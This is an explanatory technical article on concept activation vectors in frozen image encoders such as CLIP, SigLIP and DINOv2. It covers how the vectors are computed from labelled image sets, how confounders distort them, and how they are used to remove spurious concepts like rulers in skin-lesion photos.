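# Concept vectors in frozen image encoders: extracting them from labelled images and using them to remove or add a concept

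## Frozen image encoders, linear probes and the idea of a concept vector

A concept activation vector, or concept vector, is a direction in a neural network's activation space that represents something a person can name, such as stripes, eyeglasses or a snowy background. Researchers compute it from two sets of images, one with the concept and one without. They first used these vectors to find out which concepts an image classifier relied on. Later they also used them to alter what a classifier does, by removing a concept from an image's numerical representation or adding one, while leaving the large network that produces the representation unchanged.

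*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such edits, uses a training set of skin-lesion photographs in which a ruler lies beside most of the malignant lesions and fewer than a third of the benign ones. A classifier trained on these photographs can learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. One remedy is to retrain it on better photographs, if they are available. Another is to remove "ruler" from the numerical description of each picture, which takes about 1,500 multiplications per picture.

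### What an encoder outputs

An image encoder, written φ, is a neural network that turns a picture x into a list of numbers, the embedding h = φ(x). The encoder is frozen if its users do not change its weights. Three public encoders recur in this work: CLIP from OpenAI, SigLIP from Google DeepMind and DINOv2 from Meta. The versions used here are all vision transformers (ViTs), networks that cut a picture into small square patches and combine information across the patches over many layers. The name ViT-B/14 denotes a base-sized model with patches 14 pixels wide, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 256 patches. The network finally condenses the information from these patches into a single vector.

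That vector has 768 entries in CLIP ViT-L/14, SigLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 ViT-B/14, which Zaigrajew and colleagues chose because the lengths match. The length is a design choice, and CLIP ViT-L/14 uses 1,024-entry vectors internally before shortening them in a final linear step. Smaller CLIP transformers output 512 entries. *A Patch is More Than a Token* (2026) gives lengths from 384 to 1,280 for four of the sizes of *DINOv3* (2025), the successor to DINOv2.

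The encoders differ more in how they were trained. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet, each with its accompanying text. A second network turned the text into a vector of the same length as the picture's embedding. At every step the researchers took 32,768 picture-text pairs and adjusted both networks so that each picture's embedding lined up with the embedding of its own text and not with the other 32,767. In this loss, the score of the right text counts only relative to the scores of all the others. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced this comparison with a separate yes-or-no decision about whether each picture and text match. This saves memory and works better with batches under about 16,000 pairs,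 but the encoder still learns from captions.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 on 142 million pictures without captions, because a caption only approximates what a picture contains. They used two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The training pushes the student's output for one crop of a picture towards the teacher's output for another crop of the same picture. It does the same for individual patches that are hidden from the student. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The ViT-B/14 version learned in a similar way, but its teacher was a larger, frozen model.

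The difference between the encoders shows when a picture has writing on it. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained small classifiers on the embeddings of ten kinds of picture, overlaying each training picture with the name of its class to make the classifiers sensitive to text. They then tested the classifiers on pictures overlaid with the wrong word. Writing "husky" across photographs of cats lowered the accuracy of the CLIP-based classifier by 42 percentage points and the SigLIP-based one by 16, but did not lower the accuracy of the DINOv2-based one. With "church" written across goldfish, the drops were 24, 12 and 0 points. The researchers chose these pairs because they did the most damage, and each class had only fifty test pictures, so the numbers illustrate the contrast but don't reliably measure its size. The same watermark is therefore a good test of concept removal for CLIP but useless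 for DINOv2, where there is no damage to repair.

The two families have since become more similar. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) kept SigLIP's architecture, added a captioning task, and used student-teacher and masked-patch losses similar to DINO's for the last fifth of training. The "SigLIP" in the watermark experiment is a SigLIP 2 model, so the encoder that lost less accuracy had both kinds of training.

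### Measuring along a direction

Working with embeddings takes a few vector operations, which can be shown in three dimensions. Let h = (2, 1, 2) be an embedding and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) a direction. The length of v is 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² + 0² = 1.

- The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results: v·h = 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.0. When v is a concept vector of length 1, this number is the projection score, which researchers read as how strongly the picture shows the concept.
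- The projection of h onto v is the part of h that lies along v, here 2.0 × v = (1.2, 1.6, 0).
- Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. The length of h is 3, so the cosine is 2.0 / (3 × 1) = 0.67. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

Doubling h doubles the projection score but does not change the cosine, so the two measures can rank pictures differently. The embedding (0.9, 1.2, 0) has a projection score of 1.5, lower than h's 2.0, but its cosine is 1 because it points exactly along v. During training, CLIP and SigLIP compare pictures with texts by cosine, which does not depend on the length of the embeddings.

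### Heads, probes and AUC

To use a frozen encoder for a task, one trains a small classifier, called the head and written ψ, on its embeddings. A linear head has a weight vector u and an offset b for each class, computes each class's score as u·h + b, and picks the class with the highest score. If the weights for "zebra" are (1, 0.5, −1) and the offset is zero, the embedding above gets a zebra score of 2 + 0.5 − 2 = 0.5. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained both a linear head and a two-layer head on each dataset and kept whichever did better on validation data.

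A linear probe has the same form, but it is used to test whether a property can be read from a network's internal numbers. Alain and Bengio introduced the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and observed that classes become easier to separate linearly at deeper layers. Suppose a probe for stripes has weights (3, 4, 0) and offset −9. For h it computes 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.73. Like every linear probe, this one also supplies a direction, because its weight vector is perpendicular to the plane where the sum is zero. Dividing the weights by their length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), the direction v from before.

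Radford and colleagues judged encoders by linear classifiers, although retraining the whole network usually scores higher, because retraining can cover up what the encoder failed to learn. A linear classifier is too inflexible to do so. On ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 object classes, Oquab and colleagues measured 84.3% accuracy for a linear classifier on frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 and 84.5% on DINOv2 ViT-B/14. Their procedure could also draw on earlier layers and on averaged patch vectors, so a classifier limited to the 768 numbers might do slightly worse. Retraining their largest model raised its accuracy from 86.5% to 88.5%, so freezing the encoder lowered accuracy only a little on this test.

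Researchers commonly use the AUC (area under the curve) to judge how well a direction detects a concept. It is the chance that a random picture with the concept has a higher projection score than a random picture without it. If three striped pictures score 2.0, 1.5 and 0.9, and three plain ones score 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1, the striped picture scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC needs no threshold for what counts as "striped", but it measures only detection, so an AUC near 1 doesn't guarantee that an edit along the same direction will work.

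### Where the concept vector comes from

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) named and first defined the concept vector in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They wanted to explain ordinary image classifiers in terms that people use, including terms that are not among the classifier's classes. Their method uses a set of pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. It runs both sets through the network, records the outputs of a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier on them to tell the two sets apart. The concept vector is perpendicular to the plane that separates the sets and points towards the concept pictures. In some cases, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

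Kim and colleagues then asked how the classifier's output responds to a tiny step along that direction. Write f(x) for the numbers at the chosen layer and g(f(x)) for the score that the rest of the network computes from them for a class such as "zebra". The sensitivity of the class to the concept, for one picture, is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [g(f(x) + εv) − g(f(x))] / ε = ∇g(f(x)) · v.

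A positive S means that slightly more "striped" would raise the zebra score for that picture. The TCAV score (testing with concept activation vectors) is the share of a class's pictures for which this holds:

TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures).

If 80 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. The score uses only the sign of S, so a weak influence counts as much as a strong one.

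Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. For example, in one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, a "dotted" vector had a high score for zebras but failed this test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" consistently scored highest.

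They also tested the method on a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They could then tell from a network's accuracy on pictures without captions whether it had relied on the image or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these results for the two classes they report. Fifty people who instead saw saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most, correctly identified whether the image or the caption was more important 52% of the time, barely above chance. This small experiment supports using the vector to measure how much a network relies on a concept, but it doesn't show whether the vector can also be used for editing.

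Later work used concept vectors for editing. A small step along v measures how a classifier responds to stripes, so a large step might make the classifier behave as though stripes were present, and a step in the opposite direction as though they were absent. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe this shift from explaining with the vectors to intervening with them, which is called steering in language models and has mostly been used to remove biases in vision.

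### The linear assumption

A derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of one embedding. An edit moves the embedding some distance, so it requires a stronger assumption about how the encoder arranges its output. This assumption is usually called the linear representation hypothesis, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces in its current form to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) formulates it as the claim that a network represents a set of features as a weighted sum of their vectors. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree on the exact formulation, but it gives a mathematical interpretation with two parts, both of which matter for editing.

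First, features add, so putting stripes on an object shifts its embedding in the same direction whatever else the picture contains. Second, bolder stripes shift it further in that direction. The embedding is therefore h = r + s·v, where r is the contribution of everything else in the picture and s is the strength of the concept. Take r = (1, 0, 2) for a plain horse and the same v as before. Faint stripes with s = 0.5 give (1.3, 0.4, 2), and bold ones with s = 2 give (2.2, 1.6, 2). The projection scores are 0.6 for the plain horse, 1.1 for the faint stripes and 2.6 for the bold ones. The plain horse scores above zero because r has a small component along v.

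*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the weak claim that some features are approximately directions from the strong claim that all or nearly all are. Editing a single concept requires only the weak claim, provided it holds for that concept. Leaving other concepts unchanged also requires their directions to be at right angles to v, and in practice they seldom are exactly.

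*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. The direction that an encoder adds for a concept may differ from the direction that best reads the concept out. Suppose, in two dimensions, that stripes add (1, 0) and grass adds (1, 1). A probe that responds to stripes and ignores grass needs weights proportional to (1, −1), since (1, −1)·(1, 1) = 0. Imitating the effect of stripes, however, requires adding (1, 0). A good detector can therefore be a poor editing tool even when the linear assumption holds perfectly. For some concepts it does not hold, and a single direction is then not enough.

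### Why edit the final embedding

A concept vector can be applied at any layer, and Kim and colleagues computed theirs at many. The final embedding is the simplest place to edit. A transformer's inner layers hold one vector for every patch, so editing there requires choosing which layer and which vectors to change. Later layers may also partly undo the change, which researchers call the Hydra effect. The final embedding is a single vector with no encoder layers after it. Zaigrajew and colleagues give these reasons for working there, since a failed edit can then be attributed to the concept vector rather than the choice of layer. This approach also takes little compute, because they ran each picture through the encoder only once, stored the embedding, and computed the concept vectors on an ordinary processor.

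With a linear head, moving h by α along v changes a class score by exactly α(u·v) for every picture. For the zebra weights (1, 0.5, −1) and the v used above, u·v = 1, so a step of 0.5 raises the zebra score by 0.5. The sensitivity S is also the same for every picture, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. With a two-layer head, the effect of a step can differ between pictures because it depends on which of the head's units are active.

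## Collecting images with and without the concept

A concept vector is extracted from positive images, which show the concept, and negative images, which lack it. The negatives matter as much as the positives because the vector reflects every average difference between the two sets, including those unrelated to the concept.

The simplest concept vector, the difference in means, shows why. It runs from the average embedding of the negatives to the average embedding of the positives. If every embedding has the form h = r + s·v, as the linear assumption holds, then

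mean of positives − mean of negatives = (s₁ − s₀)·v + (r₁ − r₀).

Here s₁ and s₀ are the average strengths of the concept in the two sets, and r₁ and r₀ are the average contributions of everything else. Suppose that stripes add (0.6, 0.8, 0) to an embedding and grass adds (0, 0, 1). If 80% of the striped pictures contain grass but only 20% of the others do, the difference in means is (0.6, 0.8, 0.6). Its cosine with the true stripe direction is 0.86, and an edit along it changes grass as well as stripes. A linear probe has a similar problem because it gives weight to any feature that helps separate the two sets.

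### Random, matched and paired negatives

Negatives can be random images, images that match the positives in everything but the concept, or unaltered copies of the positives. Zaigrajew and colleagues used all three kinds, depending on what each dataset allowed.

| Dataset | Task | Concepts | Training images | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Male or not | 39 other facial attributes | 162,770 | Random faces without the concept |
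| ISIC | Benign or malignant skin lesion | Rulers, hair and other artefacts | 1,822 | Random images without the artefact |
| Counteranimal | Animal species | Backgrounds such as snow or water | 5,485 | Random images with other backgrounds |
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Land or water background | 4,795 | Same type of bird, other background |
| ImageNet-W | Ten object classes | A word overlaid on the image | 11,700 | The same images without the word |
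| ImageNet-C | The same ten classes | Noise, blur, fog and other corruptions | Not stated separately | The same images, uncorrupted |

Random images are the easiest negatives to collect. Some will show the concept by chance, but this does little harm to a difference in means. If a share p of the negatives shows the concept, and these are typical images of the concept, the difference shrinks by a factor of 1 − p and keeps its direction. In CelebA, 48% of the training faces are smiling, so random negatives would roughly halve the length of a "smiling" vector. Scaling the vector to length 1 undoes the shrinkage but roughly doubles the effect of sampling noise.

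Confounding is more serious, because it changes the direction. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels each. Of the 6,642 training faces labelled "mustache", 99.96% (all but about three) are also labelled "male", compared with about 39% of the faces without a moustache. A moustache vector computed with random negatives therefore also contains much of the difference between male and female faces.

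*ICON decomposition* (2026) describes experiments by Erogullari and colleagues on CelebA. The vectors for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction, because beards and neckties both occur almost only in pictures of men. Steering an image generator towards neckties also added facial hair.

Such overlaps need to be compared with the base rate. Zaigrajew and colleagues list "no beard" as the main confounder of "smiling" because 88% of smiling faces have no beard, but the same is true of 83% of all training faces, so the two labels are only weakly related. Having a moustache is much more strongly related to being male, since 99.96% of faces with moustaches are male, compared with 42% of all training faces.

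The usual remedy is to hold the confounder constant. CelebA has more than 61,000 training pictures of men without a moustache, and using only these as negatives would remove the average difference in sex between the two sets. This works only for labelled attributes, and it can't show how a moustache would change the embedding of a woman's face.

Matching helps in Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds so that 95% of the training birds of each type appear in their expected habitat. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. About 98% of the images with a land background therefore show a landbird, compared with 15% of those with a water background. In preliminary experiments, Zaigrajew and colleagues found that vectors from random samples captured the bird rather than the background. They then kept the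 bird type the same within each comparison, using landbirds on land and on water for the "land" vector, and waterbirds on water and on land for the "water" vector.

If the background has the same effect on both types of bird, these two vectors should point in opposite directions. For the difference in means, their cosine was −0.76 with CLIP, −0.82 with SigLIP and −0.50 with DINOv2, so the matched vectors share much, but not all, of the background direction. Sampling noise may explain part of the difference from −1, since only 56 training images show a waterbird on land.

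Counterfactual pairs are made by adding the concept to an image and keeping both versions, which avoids the search for matching images. ImageNet-W adds the watermarks described earlier, and ImageNet-C applies one of 19 corruptions at five strengths. Zaigrajew and colleagues left out the greatest strength because it often hides the object. Everything else in the image is the same in both versions, so r₁ − r₀ is zero.

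Pairing also reduces noise. Suppose that one entry of the embedding varies between images with a standard deviation of 1, while the watermark's effect on it has a standard deviation of 0.2. The error in the average difference is about √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14 with two separate sets of 100 images, but 0.2/√100 = 0.02 with 100 pairs. The paired sets did need the fewest images to give a stable vector, but once there were 500 images per set, breaking up the pairs made little difference to removal with a difference in means. Pairing works only for concepts that software can add to an image, such as watermarks and blur, and not for age or habitat.

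### When the dataset does not allow a clean comparison

The ruler example comes from ISIC, a collection of photographs in which researchers labelled eight artefacts, including rulers, hair, dark corners and gel bubbles. Zaigrajew and colleagues used a version that deliberately reverses the link between rulers and malignancy between the training and test sets. Rulers appear in 81% of malignant and 31% of benign images in the training set, but in 8% and 86% in the test set. About 40% of the training images with a ruler are malignant, compared with about 6% of those without one, so a ruler vector made with random negatives also contains signs of cancer. Comparing only benign images would avoid this, and the training set has 446 with a ruler and about 1,000 without. The researchers left out four of the eight artefacts, which had fewer than 500 training examples each.

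Images in Counteranimal can't be matched by species, because each species in the training set appears on only one background. The dataset contains photographs of animals from the iNaturalist app, divided into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained on the common ones and tested on the uncommon ones. All 112 polar bears in the training set are on snow, and all 109 in the test set are on greenery. The best available substitute for matching is to include many species in each set. A "green" set with many species depends less on any one of them, though it may still differ from the "water" set in the kinds of animal it contains.

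Labels are sometimes wrong. Zaigrajew and colleagues planned to use MetaShift, which groups images by object and context, such as cats with keyboards or cats in sinks. They dropped it after finding that some of the cat and dog images had no cat or dog and others lacked the labelled context, but they don't give an error rate. Purely random errors would only shorten a concept vector computed as a difference in means. If 10% of the labels in each set were wrong, the vector would keep 80% of its length. Systematic errors, such as annotators mistaking shadows for moustaches, would also change its direction.

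### How many images are enough

Zaigrajew and colleagues varied the number of images per set from 10 to 500. On CelebA, vectors based on means or medians settled at about 300 images per set. Classifier vectors, which come from the weights of a linear probe, were still getting better at detecting their concept and more distinct from other concepts' vectors at 500. On watermarked images, the mean-based vectors needed only 50 to 100. The researchers measured stability partly by the cosine between each vector and the one from 500 images. This is always 1 at 500 images, so it cannot show whether a vector would change with more data.

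Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, approached the question mathematically. They considered the common situation in which labelled concept images are scarce and random images plentiful. The number of concept images stays fixed while the number of random images, N, grows. Let β_N be the weights of a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, trained on these two sets, and let β_∞ be their limit for unlimited random images. The theorem is that, for large N,

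√N · (β_N − β_∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance.

Under a further technical condition, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N. Ten times as many random images cut the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The random images surround the average concept image, so that a minimum share of them lies some distance away from it in every direction.
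- The offset α of the logistic regression falls at a rate that keeps N·e^α close to a finite constant as N grows.
- The weights converge to a fixed vector.
- Extremely large embeddings are rare, which is always true if the entries have an upper and lower limit.

The theorem depends heavily on the third assumption. It gives the speed at which the vector settles but assumes that the vector does settle.

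Wenkmann and Garreau tested the prediction on images, tables of personal data, film reviews, and models that combine images with text, including CLIP. For each N between 10 and 300, they computed 50 vectors from different random samples and measured their variance. They report that the variance fell roughly as 1/N throughout, but their fitted curves differ clearly between methods. In one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, an exact 1/N law would reduce the variance 30-fold between N = 10 and N = 300. The fitted reductions were about 21-fold for the difference in means, 7-fold for logistic regression and only 1.6-fold for a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier. They measured inner layers rather than final embeddings, and they advise recalibrating the numbers for each new model or layer.

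More random images cannot make up for too few concept images. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, derived the covariance of the difference in means as Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂, where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances within the two sets and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. If each set has a total variance of 1 and contains 50 images, the total variance of the vector is 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. With 500 random images it falls to 0.022, and with unlimited random images it is still 0.02. Wenkmann and Garreau also found that adding concept images made the vectors more stable.

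TCAV scores can remain unstable even when the vector is stable, because they count only the sign of each image's sensitivity. If 20 of 100 zebra images have a sensitivity close to zero, a tiny change in the vector can flip all 20 signs and move the score from 0.8 to 1.0. Wenkmann and Garreau identify these borderline images as the main reason the variance of the scores often stops falling. Averaging the scores of s independent runs divides this variance by s.

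They therefore recommend dividing the random images among several small runs and averaging the results to get a stable TCAV score, but using one large run with the difference in means to get a stable direction, which editing requires. Splitting the images would not make the direction more stable, because averaging difference-in-means vectors from runs with the same positives and equal shares of the negatives gives exactly the vector from all the images.

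### Where the images come from

A vector computed from a large sample is stable, but it may point in the wrong direction if the images come from an unsuitable source. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used two public datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, to compute separate vectors for the same 32 concepts in the same scene classifier. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC above 0.85, but the average cosine between the two vectors for a concept was 0.078, with 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock". Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have a cosine close to zero, so most of these pairs had little in common.

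Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the datasets' different make-up. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Sampling noise may have contributed too, especially for rare concepts, and comparing vectors from two halves of the same dataset would show how much. The researchers recommend images that resemble the model's training data. For editing, the natural choice is images from the same source as those the head will classify.

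*Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that a vector can also depend on where the concept appears in the image, so positives that always have it in the same corner are a poor sample. The paper introduces Elements, a synthetic dataset from which researchers can build image sets to test such effects. Schnoor and colleagues point out that the choice of negatives is largely arbitrary, and they manipulated a vector to push the sensitivities of selected classes towards the sign they wanted. This was a deliberate attack, so the result is a severe case rather than a typical one.

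### Vectors from text

A written description can replace labelled images when none are available. CLIP embeds texts and images in the same space, so the embedding of "a photo of red food" can serve as a concept vector. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) extended this in *Text2Concept* to encoders trained without text. They passed the ImageNet training images through both CLIP and the other encoder, and trained a linear layer to predict the CLIP embedding from the other encoder's embedding. They could then compare any image embedding from the other encoder with any text. One linear layer per encoder is enough for any number of concepts.

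If the linear layer is Wh + b and the text embedding is t, the match before normalisation is t·(Wh + b) = (Wᵀt)·h + t·b. The vector Wᵀt is thus a direction in the second encoder's space. It can be used to read the concept, but it need not be the best direction for editing it. Moayeri and colleagues also tried mapping the text from CLIP into the other encoder's space, but this worked less well.

On RIVAL10, a dataset with 28 labelled attributes, the text vectors reached an average AUC of 0.8 without any labelled examples. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on only the 28 attribute scores, a design called a concept bottleneck model, and it identified the object class with 93.8% accuracy. This accuracy is weak evidence that the vectors represent the attributes they are named after, because *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that such linear models stay accurate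 even when random words replace the concepts. The AUC is better evidence, and it suggests that text vectors are useful for a first search, after which a person can check and label the images.

### A checklist before computing the vector

- Take positives and negatives from the same source as the images for the task, and look through a sample of both.
- Count how often each other label, including the task label, occurs in the two sets. Where the shares differ, match the sets on that label.
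- Put all images of one person or patient into the same split. Otherwise a probe can score well by recognising the individual.
- Check for duplicates between splits. In ISIC, the validation images were also in the training set, so Zaigrajew and colleagues evaluated their vectors on the test set instead.
- Compute each embedding once, and store it with the image's identifier and the exact version of the encoder.
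- Compute the vector separately from two halves of the training images. A low cosine between the results means that the sets are too small.
- Keep a test set that plays no part in choosing the concept images, the method or the strength of the edit.

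## Computing the vector from the two sets

There are many ways to get a single direction from the embeddings of the positives and negatives, and Zaigrajew and colleagues compared 16. Most either measure how the average embedding differs between the two sets or train a classifier to separate the sets and use its weights. These two approaches can give clearly different directions, even with unlimited images and perfect labels. The classifier's direction is usually better for detecting the concept, while the difference between the averages better describes how an embedding changes when the concept appears.

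In the formulas below, μ₁ is the average embedding of the positives, μ₀ is the average embedding of the negatives, and π is the fraction of images that are positives. The overall average is μ = πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀. The label y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. The formulas leave out the last step, which scales each vector to length 1.

### Averages, medians and single entries

The difference in means is

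v = μ₁ − μ₀.

The difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀, needs no training and has no settings to tune. It is also the least-squares solution for d when each embedding is predicted as a + y·d, where y is the image's label (0 or 1) and the vectors a and d are the same for all images. The solution for a is μ₀.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed the pattern-based CAV. It fits a straight line for each entry of the embedding, with the concept label as the input and the entry as the output, and collects the slopes:

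v = Cov(h, y) / Var(y).

FastCAV saves computation by not training a classifier. It subtracts the overall average, μ, from each positive and averages the results, which gives v = μ₁ − μ, where μ₁ is the average of the positives.

With yes-or-no labels, all three methods give the same direction. For FastCAV,

μ₁ − μ = μ₁ − πμ₁ − (1 − π)μ₀ = (1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀).

For the pattern-based CAV, the average of y·h over all images is πμ₁, because the negatives contribute zero. Therefore

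Cov(h, y) = πμ₁ − πμ = π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀),

and dividing by Var(y) = π(1 − π) leaves μ₁ − μ₀. With 100 positives and 300 negatives, for example, FastCAV gives a vector 0.75 times as long as the other two, and scaling to length 1 removes this difference.

Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed the equivalence when they found cosines above 0.99 between the three vectors, and then proved it for FastCAV with sets of equal size. The proof above works for sets of any size, if μ is the average of the same two sets. The pattern-based formula is still useful when labels are graded, as with the strength of a blur, because the slope then uses all the grades.

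The difference in medians uses the median of each entry instead of the mean, to limit the effect of outliers. If an entry is 1 in four positives and 11 in a fifth, its mean is 3 but its median is 1. But the median also discounts real changes that affect a minority of images. If a concept strongly raises an entry in 40% of the positives, the median rises only slightly, however large the change is.

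AurA, which comes from work on reducing toxic output in language models, treats every entry of the embedding as a detector of its own. It computes the AUC of each entry j and sets

v_j = 2(AUC_j − 0.5) if AUC_j is above 0.5, and v_j = 0 otherwise.

An entry with an AUC of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8. Because the AUC depends only on rankings, outliers have little influence, but it also discards the size of the change. AurA ignores every entry that the concept lowers. If a concept adds (0.6, −0.8) to an embedding, AurA returns (1, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.6 with the true direction. No entry of an AurA vector is negative, so the vectors for two opposite concepts, such as land and water backgrounds, cannot point in opposite directions.

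### Classifier vectors

A classifier vector is the weight vector w of a linear probe that computes w·h + b. The usual choices are logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM). With labels t of +1 for positives and −1 for negatives, logistic regression minimises

average of log(1 + exp(−t(w·h + b))) + λ‖w‖²,

and the SVM minimises

average of max(0, 1 − t(w·h + b)) + λ‖w‖².

The first term penalises images on the wrong side of the separating plane, and the second penalises large weights, with a strength λ that the researcher chooses. The quantity t(w·h + b) is positive when the image is on the correct side. When it equals 2, the logistic loss is 0.13 and the SVM's loss is zero. Every image therefore influences a logistic regression at least slightly, while only images near the plane or on the wrong side of it influence an SVM.

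Pahde and colleagues also tested two probes that predict the label by least squares. Lasso penalises the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to zero, and ridge regression penalises their squares. Ridge regression has an explicit solution, which makes the relation to the difference in means visible:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Cov(h, y),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the embeddings and I is the identity matrix. As shown above, Cov(h, y) points along the difference in means. The classifier vector is thus the difference in means after multiplication by a matrix that reduces the weight of directions in which the embeddings vary a lot.

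### Principal components

The first principal component of a set of points is the direction along which they vary most. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested three vectors of this kind. The simplest is the first principal component of both sets together, which does not use the labels. It matches the concept only if the concept is the greatest source of variation, which is more plausible for heavy image noise than for a moustache. The second is the first principal component of the positives alone. If all positives show the concept equally strongly, the concept adds no variation among them, and this vector does not capture it.

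The third, LAT (linear artificial tomography), does use the labels. It pairs each positive hᵢ with a negative hⱼ, computes the difference (hᵢ − hⱼ)/‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖, and takes the first principal component of these differences. Zaigrajew and colleagues used counterfactual pairs where they had them. Otherwise they paired images at random, so the differences also include every other way the two images differ.

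LAT computes principal components of the differences between pairs, and standard software subtracts the average difference first. If every difference runs from negative to positive, that average is the change one wants to find, so subtracting it leaves mostly noise. Swapping the order within a random half of the pairs avoids this by making the average close to zero.

### The estimators in a two-dimensional example

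Suppose an embedding has only two entries and the two sets are equally large. The average is (1, 0) for the positives and (−1, 0) for the negatives, so the concept raises the first entry by 2 and does not change the second. Within each set, the entries follow a normal distribution, and each has a variance of 1. Their covariance is 0.8 because something unrelated to the concept, such as the brightness of the picture, raises or lowers them together.

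The difference in means points along (1, 0). The projection scores of the two sets are then 2 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 1 within each set. For normally distributed scores,

AUC = Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here the AUC is Φ(1.41) = 0.92.

A classifier can do better by using the second entry. With weights (1, c), the gap between the sets is 2 for every c, because the averages differ only in the first entry. The variance within each set is 1 + 1.6c + c², which reaches its minimum of 0.36 at c = −0.8. The standard deviation is then 0.6, and the AUC rises to Φ(2.36) = 0.99. Scaled to length 1, these weights are (0.78, −0.62), which is 39 degrees away from the difference in means. Without a penalty, logistic regression and the SVM both approach this direction as the number of images grows.

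The second entry has an AUC of 0.5, so it contains no information about the concept on its own. It gets a large weight because it measures brightness, which the classifier can subtract from the first entry.

| Estimator | Direction | Angle to the difference in means | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means or medians, pattern-based CAV, FastCAV, AurA | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.92 |
| Best linear classifier | (0.78, −0.62) | 39° | 0.99 |
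| LAT with random pairs, without scaling or centring the differences | (0.94, 0.33) | 19° | 0.86 |
| Principal component of both sets | (0.87, 0.48) | 29° | 0.83 |
| Principal component of the positives | (0.71, 0.71) | 45° | 0.77 |

The three principal-component methods produce vectors tilted towards (0.71, 0.71), the direction in which brightness moves the embeddings, while the classifier's vector is tilted away from it. Both tilts change the vector's angle to the concept's own direction, but only the classifier's tilt improves detection.

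### Reading a concept and writing it

The same problem arose earlier in brain research. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that researchers were misreading the weights of classifiers trained on brain recordings by taking a large weight for a sensor as evidence that the brain activity of interest occurred there. In their simplest counterexample, one sensor records the signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1). The second sensor's weight is therefore as large as the first's, even though it records nothing of interest, which could mislead a surgeon who uses the weights to decide where to cut.

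Haufe and colleagues distinguish filters from patterns. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the data by amplifying it and cancelling everything else. A pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. In an embedding, the filter is a reading direction, used to measure the concept, and the pattern is a writing direction, along which the embedding moves when the concept appears. A classifier's weights are a reading direction, and the difference in means estimates the writing direction.

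The two coincide when the entries of the embedding are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Otherwise, Haufe and colleagues proved a formula that converts one into the other. For a single weight vector w, the corresponding pattern is

a = Σw / Var(w·h) = Cov(h, w·h) / Var(w·h).

In other words, we compute the classifier's score for every image and measure how each entry of the embedding varies with that score. In the two-dimensional example, the gap between the sets adds 1 to the variance of the first entry, so Σ has the rows (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −0.8) gives (1.36, 0), which points along the difference in means again. A probe fitted by ordinary least squares always gives exactly this direction. With other probes, the resulting pattern describes whatever the score measures, so it represents the concept poorly if the probe is poor.

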